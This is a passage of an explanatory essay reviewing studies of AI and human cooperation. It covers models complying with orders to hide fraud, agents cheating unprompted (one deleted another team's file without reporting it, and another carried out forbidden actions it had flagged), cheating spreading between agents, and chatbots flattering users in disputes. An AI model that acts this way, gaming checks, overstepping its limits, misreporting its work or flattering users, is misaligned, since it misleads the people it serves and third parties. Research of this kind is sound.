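*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where they acted for a company, had to protect its profits, and were told to help cover up fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed criminal instructions at least half the time, and seven did so systematically. The four that resisted were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. A model that refuses to hide a violent crime may therefore still tell a small lie for money, which is the main concern for expense systems.

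*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) reports even less resistance. Its 16 models played fraudsters on a simulated social platform, and the model that refused most often did so 0.3% of the time. But the simulation assigned them this role from the start, so the figure may not carry over to a model that is helping someone with a form.

*Blind Refusal* (2026), by contrast, reports that models usually did not help users who asked how to get round rules. They gave usable advice in only 4.2% of the cases where the rule deserved to be followed. Even where the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, they helped in only 24.6%. The results may differ because these users asked openly for a way round a rule, whereas a false number in a report looks like one more step in a routine task.

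Current models also usually reason at length before they answer, unlike the four models in the 2025 experiments. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made three families of openly available models more honest in moral dilemmas. This suggests that current models would refuse more often, but researchers would need to rerun the tax game to confirm it.

### Cheating that nobody asked for

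A model can also cheat without being asked to. Developers call this reward hacking when the model finds a way to pass a check without doing the work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios with five repetitions of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

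The rates below come from the tracker and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
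| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures do not measure how often a model would obey a user who wants to cheat. In Gray Swan's scenarios, the user wants the job done properly and is often the one the model deceives, whereas in the die-roll task the model lies for its user at someone else's expense. A model that always did exactly what its user wanted would therefore score perfectly on Gray Swan's scenarios but very badly on the die-roll task.

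Models also cheat on more specialised tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skills, counting any step outside the rules. No prompt asked the models to cheat, but all of them tried to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but still carried them out. AISI regards its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 33.0% of runs by 22 models on another set of hacking tasks. As with the dice, an explicit ban greatly reduced cheating but did not end it. A strict prompt that listed the forbidden methods and threatened failure lowered the rate to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

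Unrequested cheating by AI agents matters for cooperation among people because it makes it easier for users to deny responsibility. Someone who tells an agent to get the largest possible insurance payout may receive a false claim without hinting at one. Other users may submit false claims without knowing it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models faced programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. They clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 (27%) of the 264 episodes in which they cheated. Pressure in the instructions raised the odds of cheating by about three quarters, so a demanding user may get more dishonest work without wanting it.

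One false claim may also lead to others if agents can see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 33% of agents cheated when they had no earlier submissions to look at and passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. The share was 94% among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Insurers would have reason to worry if their customers' agents learned from past claims, although Vaid's agents worked on test problems, not insurance claims.

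### From 25 cents to a tax return

The most a participant could gain by cheating at dice was 25 cents, and there was no fine, so in the formula above g is tiny and F is zero. The results suggest that most people's moral cost was more than a few cents when they reported the rolls themselves, but that many people's fell below that when they used the dial. They don't show whether a machine could lower the moral cost of a false tax return from $400 to $200. Larger sums tempt people more, but a larger lie may also feel worse, and a taxpayer who signs a return can face penalties no matter who prepared it.

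The choice of interface makes it equally hard to forecast behaviour from the results. Tax software that asks for each figure resembles reporting in person or writing explicit rules, where most people stayed honest. An AI agent told to minimise someone's tax resembles the dial that participants could turn towards profit. But the goal of minimising tax can be honest, because there are lawful ways to pay less, whereas nobody can honestly get more money out of ten fixed die rolls. Some people who turned the dial towards profit would probably ask a real tax agent only for every deduction the law allows. Others could use the same words to hide a wish to cheat more easily than they could in the laboratory.

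The amount of cheating also depends on how often people delegate. After trying all the options in the third and fourth studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. But those tasks took minutes, and people may feel differently about a tax return that takes a weekend. Köbis and colleagues expect delegation to become more common as it gets easier, which would increase total cheating even if each request were no more dishonest than before.

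They also note that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a conversation with an accountant. If investigators can obtain the chat, the chance of being caught rises much more for someone who told the machine to declare nothing than for someone who asked only for a good refund.

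## Trusting someone whose decisions are made by AI

Delegating a decision to a machine can also change how other people treat the person who delegates. Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent negotiate the rent with a tenant who negotiates in person. The landlord still collects the money, so a tenant who takes advantage of the agent takes advantage of the landlord, but the tenant may not see it that way.

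People often cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, an effect researchers call the machine penalty. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested whether people also cooperate less when a machine decides on behalf of another person, who keeps the earnings. Of their 3,552 participants, 2,905 played games and 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones.

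### Five games with ChatGPT as a representative

The participants played five two-player games for small amounts of money. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 5 each, two defectors got 3 each, and a lone defector got 8 while the other player got 1. In the stag hunt, two cooperators got 8 each, two defectors got 4 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the other player got 1. Cooperating is therefore the best reply to a cooperator in the stag hunt, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will.

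In the trust game, the first player can send 2 units, which the researchers triple to 6, and the second player decides how much to send back. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 units and the other sets the lowest offer they will accept. If the offer is below that minimum, both get nothing. In the coordination game, both players pick one of five planets and earn more if they pick the same one.

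In each game, ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players. The researchers had given an early 2023 version the same instructions as the participants and recorded its decisions. In some groups, ChatGPT replaced this player at random half of the time. In others, this player chose whether to delegate. The other player made two decisions, one in case a human was deciding and one in case ChatGPT was. In the remaining groups, delegation was secret, so the other player knew that it was possible but not whether it had happened, and made only one decision.

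The table shows how participants behaved when they knew who was deciding for the other player.

| Participant's behaviour | Human deciding | ChatGPT deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Units returned, out of 6, after receiving trust | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
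| Units offered, out of 10, in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

All these differences are statistically significant, though most are modest. Participants who had used ChatGPT before reacted much like those who had not. Some supported players first answered seven questions about themselves so that ChatGPT could imitate their preferences, but this did not improve how others treated them.

The study's design may exaggerate the gap, because participants decided for both cases together, which could have suggested to them that the cases called for different answers. A tenant normally deals with either a landlord or an agent and doesn't have the other to compare.

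### Mistrust or exploitation

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they feel free to take advantage of it. Mistrust should fade once people learn that the machine cooperates, but people who want to exploit it would then know that they can.

The five games help to separate mistrust from a weaker sense of obligation. In the stag hunt, nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, so the fall in cooperation from 76% to 70% suggests mistrust. In the coordination game, the players' interests are the same, and participants were probably just less sure which planet ChatGPT would pick. In the trust game, the second player already has the money and has nothing to fear, so returning 8% less suggests a weaker sense of obligation, even though the money would have gone to a person. Either explanation would fit the results of the prisoner's dilemma.

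Other experiments point more towards exploitation. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people cooperated less with AI partners than with humans, even though they did not mistrust the AI. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) asked laboratory participants what they expected their partner to do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Participants cooperated less with an artificial agent than with a person, and they were more likely to defect against the agent while expecting it to cooperate. This happened even when the agent acted for a human.

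In single-round games, however, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no difference between human and artificial partners, while Dvorak and colleagues found a seven-point gap in the prisoner's dilemma. Dvorak and colleagues compared two decisions by each of more than 1,900 people, so they could detect a gap that a laboratory experiment of typical size might miss.

Yasseri and colleagues argue that reacting to a partner's behaviour and feeling obliged to return a favour are separate parts of cooperation. A person may expect a machine to cooperate and still feel that they owe it little. The paper also cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced the bias against partners people believed were machines. This is what one would expect if people defect because they can get away with it.

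### Who gained and who lost

ChatGPT cooperated every time in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so participants who feared it would defect were mistaken. A participant who defected against it in the stag hunt earned 3 units fewer than they would have by cooperating, and the person ChatGPT represented earned 7 fewer.

ChatGPT's cooperation more than made up for the machine penalty in the prisoner's dilemma. If two people each cooperate 56% of the time, they earn about 4.4 units each on average. If one lets ChatGPT decide and the other cooperates 49% of the time, their average rises to about 4.7, but the person using ChatGPT gets about 3.0 and the other player gets about 6.5.

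Dvorak and colleagues found that involving ChatGPT raised average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game. It lowered them in the coordination game, where players tried to pick the same planet and ChatGPT rarely picked the most popular one. In the trust game, ChatGPT often sent money as the first player but returned little as the second, so people who didn't trust it had good reason.

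An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), isolates the effect of the human reaction by calculating what pairs of people would earn if both behaved as they did towards ChatGPT. They would earn 6% less on average, with losses ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. People therefore cooperated less because of AI, but in most of the games ChatGPT's unusual generosity masked the losses.

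### Conversation and repeated play

The participants in these games could not talk to each other or to ChatGPT, and they never learned how a game had turned out. Both restrictions make cooperation harder. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) removed them in *Playing Against the Machine*, a laboratory experiment with 234 people. Most of the participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. With the payoffs used (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17), cooperation can last if that chance (δ) is at least 0.35, so the conditions favoured cooperation.

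Without conversation, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. Participants who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI. That difference was borderline statistically significant and was no longer clear in the last three games, but there was no sign that people cooperated less with the AI than with a human.

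The experiment cannot show that conversation removed a penalty, because no group played against humans without chatting. GPT-5.2 also did not play on anyone's behalf, unlike ChatGPT in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. It may simply have been easy to cooperate with, since it began at least nine out of ten games by cooperating and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, the human was almost always responsible.

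Participants who could chat before every round also seemed to use different strategies with human and AI partners. About 40% of those with a human partner used tit-for-tat, the most common strategy in that group. Nobody seemed to use it with the AI, where about 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% with a human. These estimates are rough, because tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look the same as long as the partner keeps cooperating. If they are right, people can cooperate with a machine without practising reciprocity, much as drivers with autosteering got past each other without taking turns.

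Conversation did not help every machine gain people's cooperation. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 participants played prisoner's dilemmas with a new partner each round. They knew whether each partner was a human or a machine, and the two exchanged messages before deciding. Each AI agent had one of three personalities. Selfish agents looked after themselves, cooperative agents tried to help their partner, and fair agents balanced both players' interests with a slight preference for their own.

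Only the fair agents got as much cooperation as humans did. Participants cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents than with humans, although these agents kept every promise. The gap for selfish agents was about twice as large. Fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. Across all the agents, participants cooperated most when the agent occasionally broke its promises.

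The fair agents also wrote different messages and reached agreements with participants more often, so their broken promises may have had nothing to do with their success, and it would be rash to conclude that machines should break promises. The poor treatment of the cooperative agents is easier to explain, because participants had a new partner every round and could not suffer later for exploiting an agent. Participants were split when guessing whether others would repay these agents' kindness or exploit it. GPT-5.2 was also kind in the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, but it met the same person again and retaliated against defection for longer than humans did.

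### One machine in a group

Many people will deal with AI representatives in groups, such as a residents' association in which one member lets an agent decide how much to pay towards repairs. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with 236 people. In each group, three participants and a simple program played ten rounds of a public goods game. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was human.

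Each of the four players received 100 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the players. A player therefore got back only 0.375 tokens for each token contributed, but if all four contributed everything, each ended up with 150.

The label had no detectable effect on contributions, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 5 tokens in either direction. Participants' contributions depended mainly on how much they and the group had contributed in the previous round. They also cooperated about equally often in a later prisoner's dilemma with a group member, whichever label they had seen.

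But participants saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell whether the fourth player was generous or stingy, or reward or punish that player individually. The setup resembles a large charity appeal more than a small team. In the residents' association, where everyone can see who paid, members might treat the member with the agent differently.

### Generous bots and overrated people

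People who do not know which of their partners are machines may draw the wrong conclusions about other people. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, studied this with 675 participants. In each round, one participant had 10 points and could ask each of two candidates a question. The participant then either kept the points or invested them in one of the candidates. The researchers tripled the investment, and the chosen candidate returned some of the 30 points.

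In some groups, half of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bots returned about 19 points on average, and the human candidates returned about 11. The bots' answers were also more than twice as long, so an attentive investor could have learned to pick them. In the first study, nobody told the investors about the bots, and they chose humans and bots about equally often. Investors in these mixed groups made a suboptimal choice 43% of the time, compared with 32% in groups without bots.

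The investors seem to have credited people with the bots' generosity. In the first round, their expectations of human candidates were about right. By the last, they expected 13.7 points from a human but got 9.7, slightly less than they had invested. Jiang and colleagues warn that people who overrate strangers could be exploited and eventually stop trusting anyone. In their experiment, though, investors in the groups with bots still invested in 86% of rounds, not significantly less often than the 93% in the human-only groups. Human candidates did not become less trustworthy either.

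The same confusion could have the opposite effect if hidden machines were less cooperative than people, because those who met them might come to think worse of people. Jiang and colleagues did not test this effect, which would harm cooperation more directly.

### Advice for one player only

Some people will make their own decisions but get better advice than others. In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) gave one player in some pairs a chatbot that could suggest what to do, and told both players about it. They compared these pairs with pairs without a chatbot. The 484 people in the final sample played either a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma once.

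The researchers found no significant change in cooperation, but the groups were too small to rule out a real effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, 28% of the players with a chatbot cooperated, compared with 48% of players in the same role without one. With about 50 players in each group, this 20-point difference was not statistically significant. A larger study might find that the advice makes people noticeably more selfish, or that the difference was due to chance.

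There is some evidence that players without a chatbot judged the others more harshly. In the prisoner's dilemma, they rated people with AI help as more competitive than the people with the help did. In the trust game, 53% of second players expected a first player with a chatbot to cooperate, compared with 82% when neither player had one. Players without AI also saw their partners as less warm. But first players rated their partners as less warm than second players did even when nobody had a chatbot, so the roles in the game may explain this, since a first player can trust someone and get nothing back.

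### How newer models play

Whether it makes sense to mistrust a person's AI representative depends on how it plays. The version of ChatGPT that always cooperated is now more than three years old. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models against each other in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When the models met only once and had no way to bind each other, they all defected every time.

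It is less clear that better reasoning makes models less cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models trained to reason before answering cooperated less than others. In their own experiments, large and small models defected alike, whether or not they reasoned first, so the results cannot show such a difference. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff, as one would expect from players with selfish goals. But an owner could give an AI representative other goals, and GPT-5.2 cooperated with people when the game continued.

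In the prisoner's dilemma of Dvorak and colleagues, a representative that always defects would reverse the earlier result and justify the mistrust that was mistaken with the old ChatGPT. If the other player still cooperates 49% of the time, the person with the representative gets about 5.5 units and the other player about 2.0. Their average falls to 3.7, well below the 4.4 that two people earn without AI.

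Tewolde and colleagues also tested four arrangements meant to give even selfish players a reason to cooperate. The models could play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's past behaviour, let a mediator decide for them, or agree on payments in advance. Mediators and payments worked best. Repeated play was much less effective when the models faced a variety of partners.

The paper's prisoner's dilemma can illustrate both of the successful methods. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both hand over their decision, and defect for anyone who hands it over alone. If one player hands over the decision, the other gets 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by staying out. Under a contract, a defector pays the other player an agreed sum.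 If the sum is more than 1, defecting against a cooperator earns less than 2, and cooperating with a defector earns more than 1, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does.

People use contracts for the same reason, and two landlords' agents could presumably use them too. But someone has to enforce a contract, whereas the payments in the simulation happened automatically.

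### Disclosure and concealment

Dvorak and colleagues found that people delegated 38% of decisions to AI when the other player would know and 41% when the other player would not. The difference is small but statistically significant, perhaps because participants expected to be treated worse if they delegated openly. Participants who delegated did not have to write a justification for their decision, which probably raised both figures.

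Secret delegation was hard to detect. When the 647 judges saw a human decision next to one by ChatGPT, they could tell which was which no better than chance in four of the five games. In the prisoner's dilemma they were right 56% of the time, partly because ChatGPT always cooperated. They did better when they could also read the reasons given for each decision, because ChatGPT's reasons were more technical.

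Participants who did not know whether ChatGPT was deciding behaved as cooperatively as they did towards a human, even though they expected many others to delegate. People who let a machine decide for them may be treated worse if they disclose it, but concealing it deceives the people they deal with.

The participants in the secret condition knew that the other player might delegate, so the researchers had not misled them, and they cooperated anyway. But such a general warning does not help people learn whom to trust. In a second study, Jiang and colleagues told all participants that some candidates could be bots. Those who did not know which ones still expected too little from bots and too much from humans.

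When Jiang and colleagues labelled each candidate as human or bot, investors at first chose humans 59% of the time. In the last five of ten rounds, they chose humans only 42% of the time, and they lost less money through poor choices than investors who saw no labels. The machine penalty disappeared with experience, at least for bots that deserved more trust than people. Dvorak and colleagues could not have observed this, because their participants got no feedback. People who deal with AI agents every week might get over an initial mistrust, but there would be little chance of that in a rare transaction, such as selling a house once in twenty years.

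Neither experiment shows what happens when people discover afterwards that a partner secretly used AI. Concealment seems most likely to damage trust at that point, so the good results found when AI use was hidden may not last outside the laboratory.

The two groups draw different lessons for the European Union's AI Act, which includes disclosure requirements. Jiang and colleagues think their results support disclosure. Dvorak and colleagues think that disclosure alone could backfire and want measures that give people more reason to trust the systems, such as rigorous independent testing. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires companies to make sure, from August 2026, that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. That duty probably does not cover a tenant who privately asks a chatbot what rent to offer and then makes the offer in their own name.

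## Advice from a chatbot in quarrels and at work

People who depend on each other for years will sometimes wrong each other, or believe they have been wronged. For cooperation to last, someone then has to admit a fault, make amends or let the matter go. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose Anna and Ben share a flat and both play tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move. Anna forgets to clean once. Ben retaliates in the next round, Anna retaliates in the one after, and they take turns defecting from then on. If a player gets 5 points for defecting while the other cooperates, 0 for cooperating while the other defects, and 3 when both cooperate, Anna and Ben now average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

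Anna can end this by accepting Ben's retaliation and cooperating in the round after it. If δ, the weight of the next round, is 0.8, she gets 15 points from that round on, compared with about 14 if she retaliates. Ben gains more, getting 15 instead of about 11. But Anna has to see Ben's retaliation as a response to her own lapse. If she is sure she did nothing wrong, it looks unprovoked and she will probably retaliate.

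Many people now discuss their quarrels with a chatbot. A chatbot that tells users they were right could make them less willing to repair the relationship, even if it never mentions revenge.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Researchers call chatbots sycophantic when they flatter their users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often this happens when people ask for personal advice. They tested 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers on three datasets. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and readers had blamed the poster in every case. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful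 actions, such as forging a signature.

The main measure is the number of answers that explicitly approved of the user's action, divided by the number that explicitly approved or disapproved.

| Text | Humans who approved | Models that approved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts where readers blamed the poster | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful actions | no comparison | 47% |

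In one of the Reddit posts, the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The human verdict was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o sided with the writer and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), this figure covers the requests for advice and the Reddit posts. The 49% is a gap in percentage points. In relative terms, the models approved more than twice as often as humans when people asked for advice.

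However, the measure leaves out most of the answers. In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 57% to 86% of answers to requests for advice, depending on the model, neither clearly approved nor disapproved. Out of all answers, GPT-5 clearly approved in about 39% and humans in about 12%. Most models still approved more often than humans by this count, but two of the smaller ones did not.

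The Reddit result is weaker evidence than the result for advice. Humans scored 0% because the researchers had picked posts where readers blamed the writer. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model answering at random would have sided with the writer half the time.

It is also unclear which people chatbots should be compared with. The human answers came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments, but someone who doesn't ask a chatbot may ask a friend, who is probably kinder than a stranger. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a critical letter, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants and expect a different amount of agreement in each role. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may flatter more or less.

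### Three experiments with 2,405 people

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether flattery affects what people intend to do after a dispute. They registered the plans for all three experiments in advance.

In the first two studies, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from Reddit. In one dispute, a couple's pregnancy announcement at a family Christmas upset a sister-in-law who had had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit readers that they were at fault. They then wrote a message to the other person.

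In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The Decoder describes two sample conversations about a sibling who had not been invited to something. The flattering chatbot supported the decision and praised how the user communicated it. The critical one called the exclusion unjustified and urged the user to consider the other person's perspective.

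Participants in all three experiments rated on a seven-point scale how right they had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, act to improve the situation, or change something about themselves. The average of these three ratings was the measure of willingness to repair. The table compares people who received flattering replies with people who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
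|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a human or an AI | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own dispute, live conversation | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the experiment where people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew the whole story and had already made up their minds. That experiment is the closest to how people use chatbots, so its figures are the best guide to the size of the effect.

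The messages participants wrote are closer to real behaviour than the ratings are. In them, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. But nobody sent the messages, and they were addressed to fictional characters.

Flattery may work partly by keeping attention on the user. In the live conversations, the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the critical chatbot did, and it raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies.

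Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI rather than a human had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. A flattering friend would presumably do the same damage, but AI flatters more often and is available in the middle of the night, right after a quarrel, when a friend would be asleep.

### The missing neutral chatbot

Everyone in these experiments got either approval or condemnation, so the results cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral comparison and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

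If criticism did make people more willing to reconcile, the experiments are also modest evidence that less flattering advice helps them do so. But the experiments measured only intentions, which participants stated minutes after a short exchange, and did not check whether anyone apologised later. Some of the conflicts may have been over for years. An apology also does not guarantee reconciliation, and no experiment seems to have followed both sides of a quarrel to see whether they made up.

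More apologising is not always better, either. For the live conversations, the researchers chose conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side, so some participants who felt more in the right after talking to the flattering chatbot may have been in the right. Declining to apologise for something that was not wrong is not defection, although a relationship may still need one of the two people to make the first move.

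A good adviser would probably behave differently from both chatbots. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), one clinician thought it was important for the chatbot to validate the client in the situation being examined. Several thought constant agreement held the client back, and one wanted the chatbot to challenge the client later in the conversation. A chatbot that sympathised first and then asked how the sister-in-law must have felt might help a family more than one that condemned the user from the start, but Cheng and colleagues did not test such a chatbot.

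### Why developers might keep the flattery

Participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise. They rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the flattering chatbot 6% to 9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

Developers train models partly on such preferences. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred. If flattering answers get higher ratings, the model becomes more flattering even if nobody at the company intended it. A company that removes the flattery risks losing users to a competitor. The other person in the quarrel has no influence on how the model is trained, because they don't rate the answer and may never learn that a chatbot gave advice.

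The incentive to flatter users has limits. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after a public backlash against its flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people could choose between response styles. Most picked the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice. Those who chose another style are potential customers for a company that offers a more candid chatbot.

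Making users aware of the problem may not be enough. Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one, perhaps because flattery can sound detached. In an example from Stanford, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model's reply described this as "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

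*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study that recruited 2,800 people to discuss a dispute with a flattering chatbot. Participants saw either no label, a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or the same warning with a description of sycophancy's social harms. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

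Changing the model itself looks more promising. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. Users could add this instruction themselves, but someone who wants to hear that they were right has little reason to, just as someone who wants to cheat will not tell the model not to cheat.

### Asking a chatbot instead of a colleague

People who find a chatbot pleasant to talk to may start to turn to it first for advice. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a flattering chatbot became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their social contacts in real life. People who enjoy each other's company less may put less effort into maintaining their relationships, though being less satisfied is not the same as cooperating less.

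At work, convenience seems to matter more than flattery. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) cites a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a colleague, given by 42%, was that it is always available. The article also quotes a manager at a building materials company: "No one really asks me anything anymore."

When colleagues ask each other questions, they also learn who knows what, which helps a team divide its work. They come to owe each other small favors too, and Chow and colleagues found that people were less inclined to take on such obligations after working with AI. Public forums may lose similar benefits when people stop posting questions there.

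In October 2026, Harvard Business Review published a survey of more than 1,000 desk workers by Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and three co-authors. It linked using AI in place of teammates to weaker teams. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that trust and coordination were at least 20% lower. SmarterArticles gives further figures that appear to come from the same survey. In these, 83% of respondents said AI took the place of a teammate when they needed quick information, 20% said they habitually went to AI instead of colleagues, and 49% said that teammates now asked AI first and so came to them less often.

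Werdmuller writes that trust drops when people start asking AI, but a survey that compares different workers cannot show that. People who already distrust their colleagues have a good reason to ask a chatbot instead. Something else may also cause both the distrust and the use of AI. Suppose 50 workers are in badly run teams, where 40% trust their colleagues, and 50 are in well-run teams, where 80% do, whether or not they ask AI first. In the badly run teams, 30 workers ask AI first, compared with 10 in the well-run teams. Then 50% of the workers who ask AI first trust their colleagues, compared with 67% of the others, so trust is a quarter lower among those who ask AI first even though AI has not affected anyone's trust.

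To find out which came first, researchers would have to follow the same workers from before they began to use AI, or give the tool to randomly chosen teams.

The survey's authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. Niederhoffer is BetterUp's chief scientist, according to the company's *The automation trap*, and Hancock directs the Stanford laboratory that worked with BetterUp on the survey. BetterUp sells employers a platform for developing their staff, and has promoted it using an earlier survey with Hancock's laboratory, so a finding that AI weakens teams is good for its business. The finding could still be right, but this is a reason to want researchers without a commercial interest to repeat the survey. The survey and the work on flattery are also not entirely independent, since Cheng has published with four of the survey's five authors and co-wrote the study by Ibrahim and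 colleagues.

### Experiments on working with AI

*Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of telling cause from effect by randomly assigning 158 participants in a laboratory to solve a difficult language task with either a human or a chatbot as their assistant. The participants then played dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The researchers also tested participants' attitudes to helping others.

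Women who had worked with the chatbot were less generous than women who had worked with a human, but men showed no such difference. Pisch and colleagues think that the women came to doubt the chatbot's goodwill and that this carried over to how they treated people. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. If half of the participants were women, only about 40 of them worked with the chatbot and 40 with a human, and an effect that appears in just one subgroup of a small experiment often disappears when someone repeats it. A dictator game also measures generosity more than cooperation, because the other player can't return a favour or punish a selfish choice.

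Because the experiment compared the chatbot with a human assistant, it cannot show whether the chatbot made the women less generous or the human assistant made them more generous. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* offers some support for the second possibility. Its participants played three bargaining games and received advice from either a human or an AI. Both kinds of advice made people more prosocial, but human advice had a larger effect. Whether a chatbot harms cooperation may therefore depend on what it replaces. An employee who asks a chatbot when no colleague is available might become more considerate, while one who asks it instead of a colleague might end up less considerate than if they had asked the colleague.

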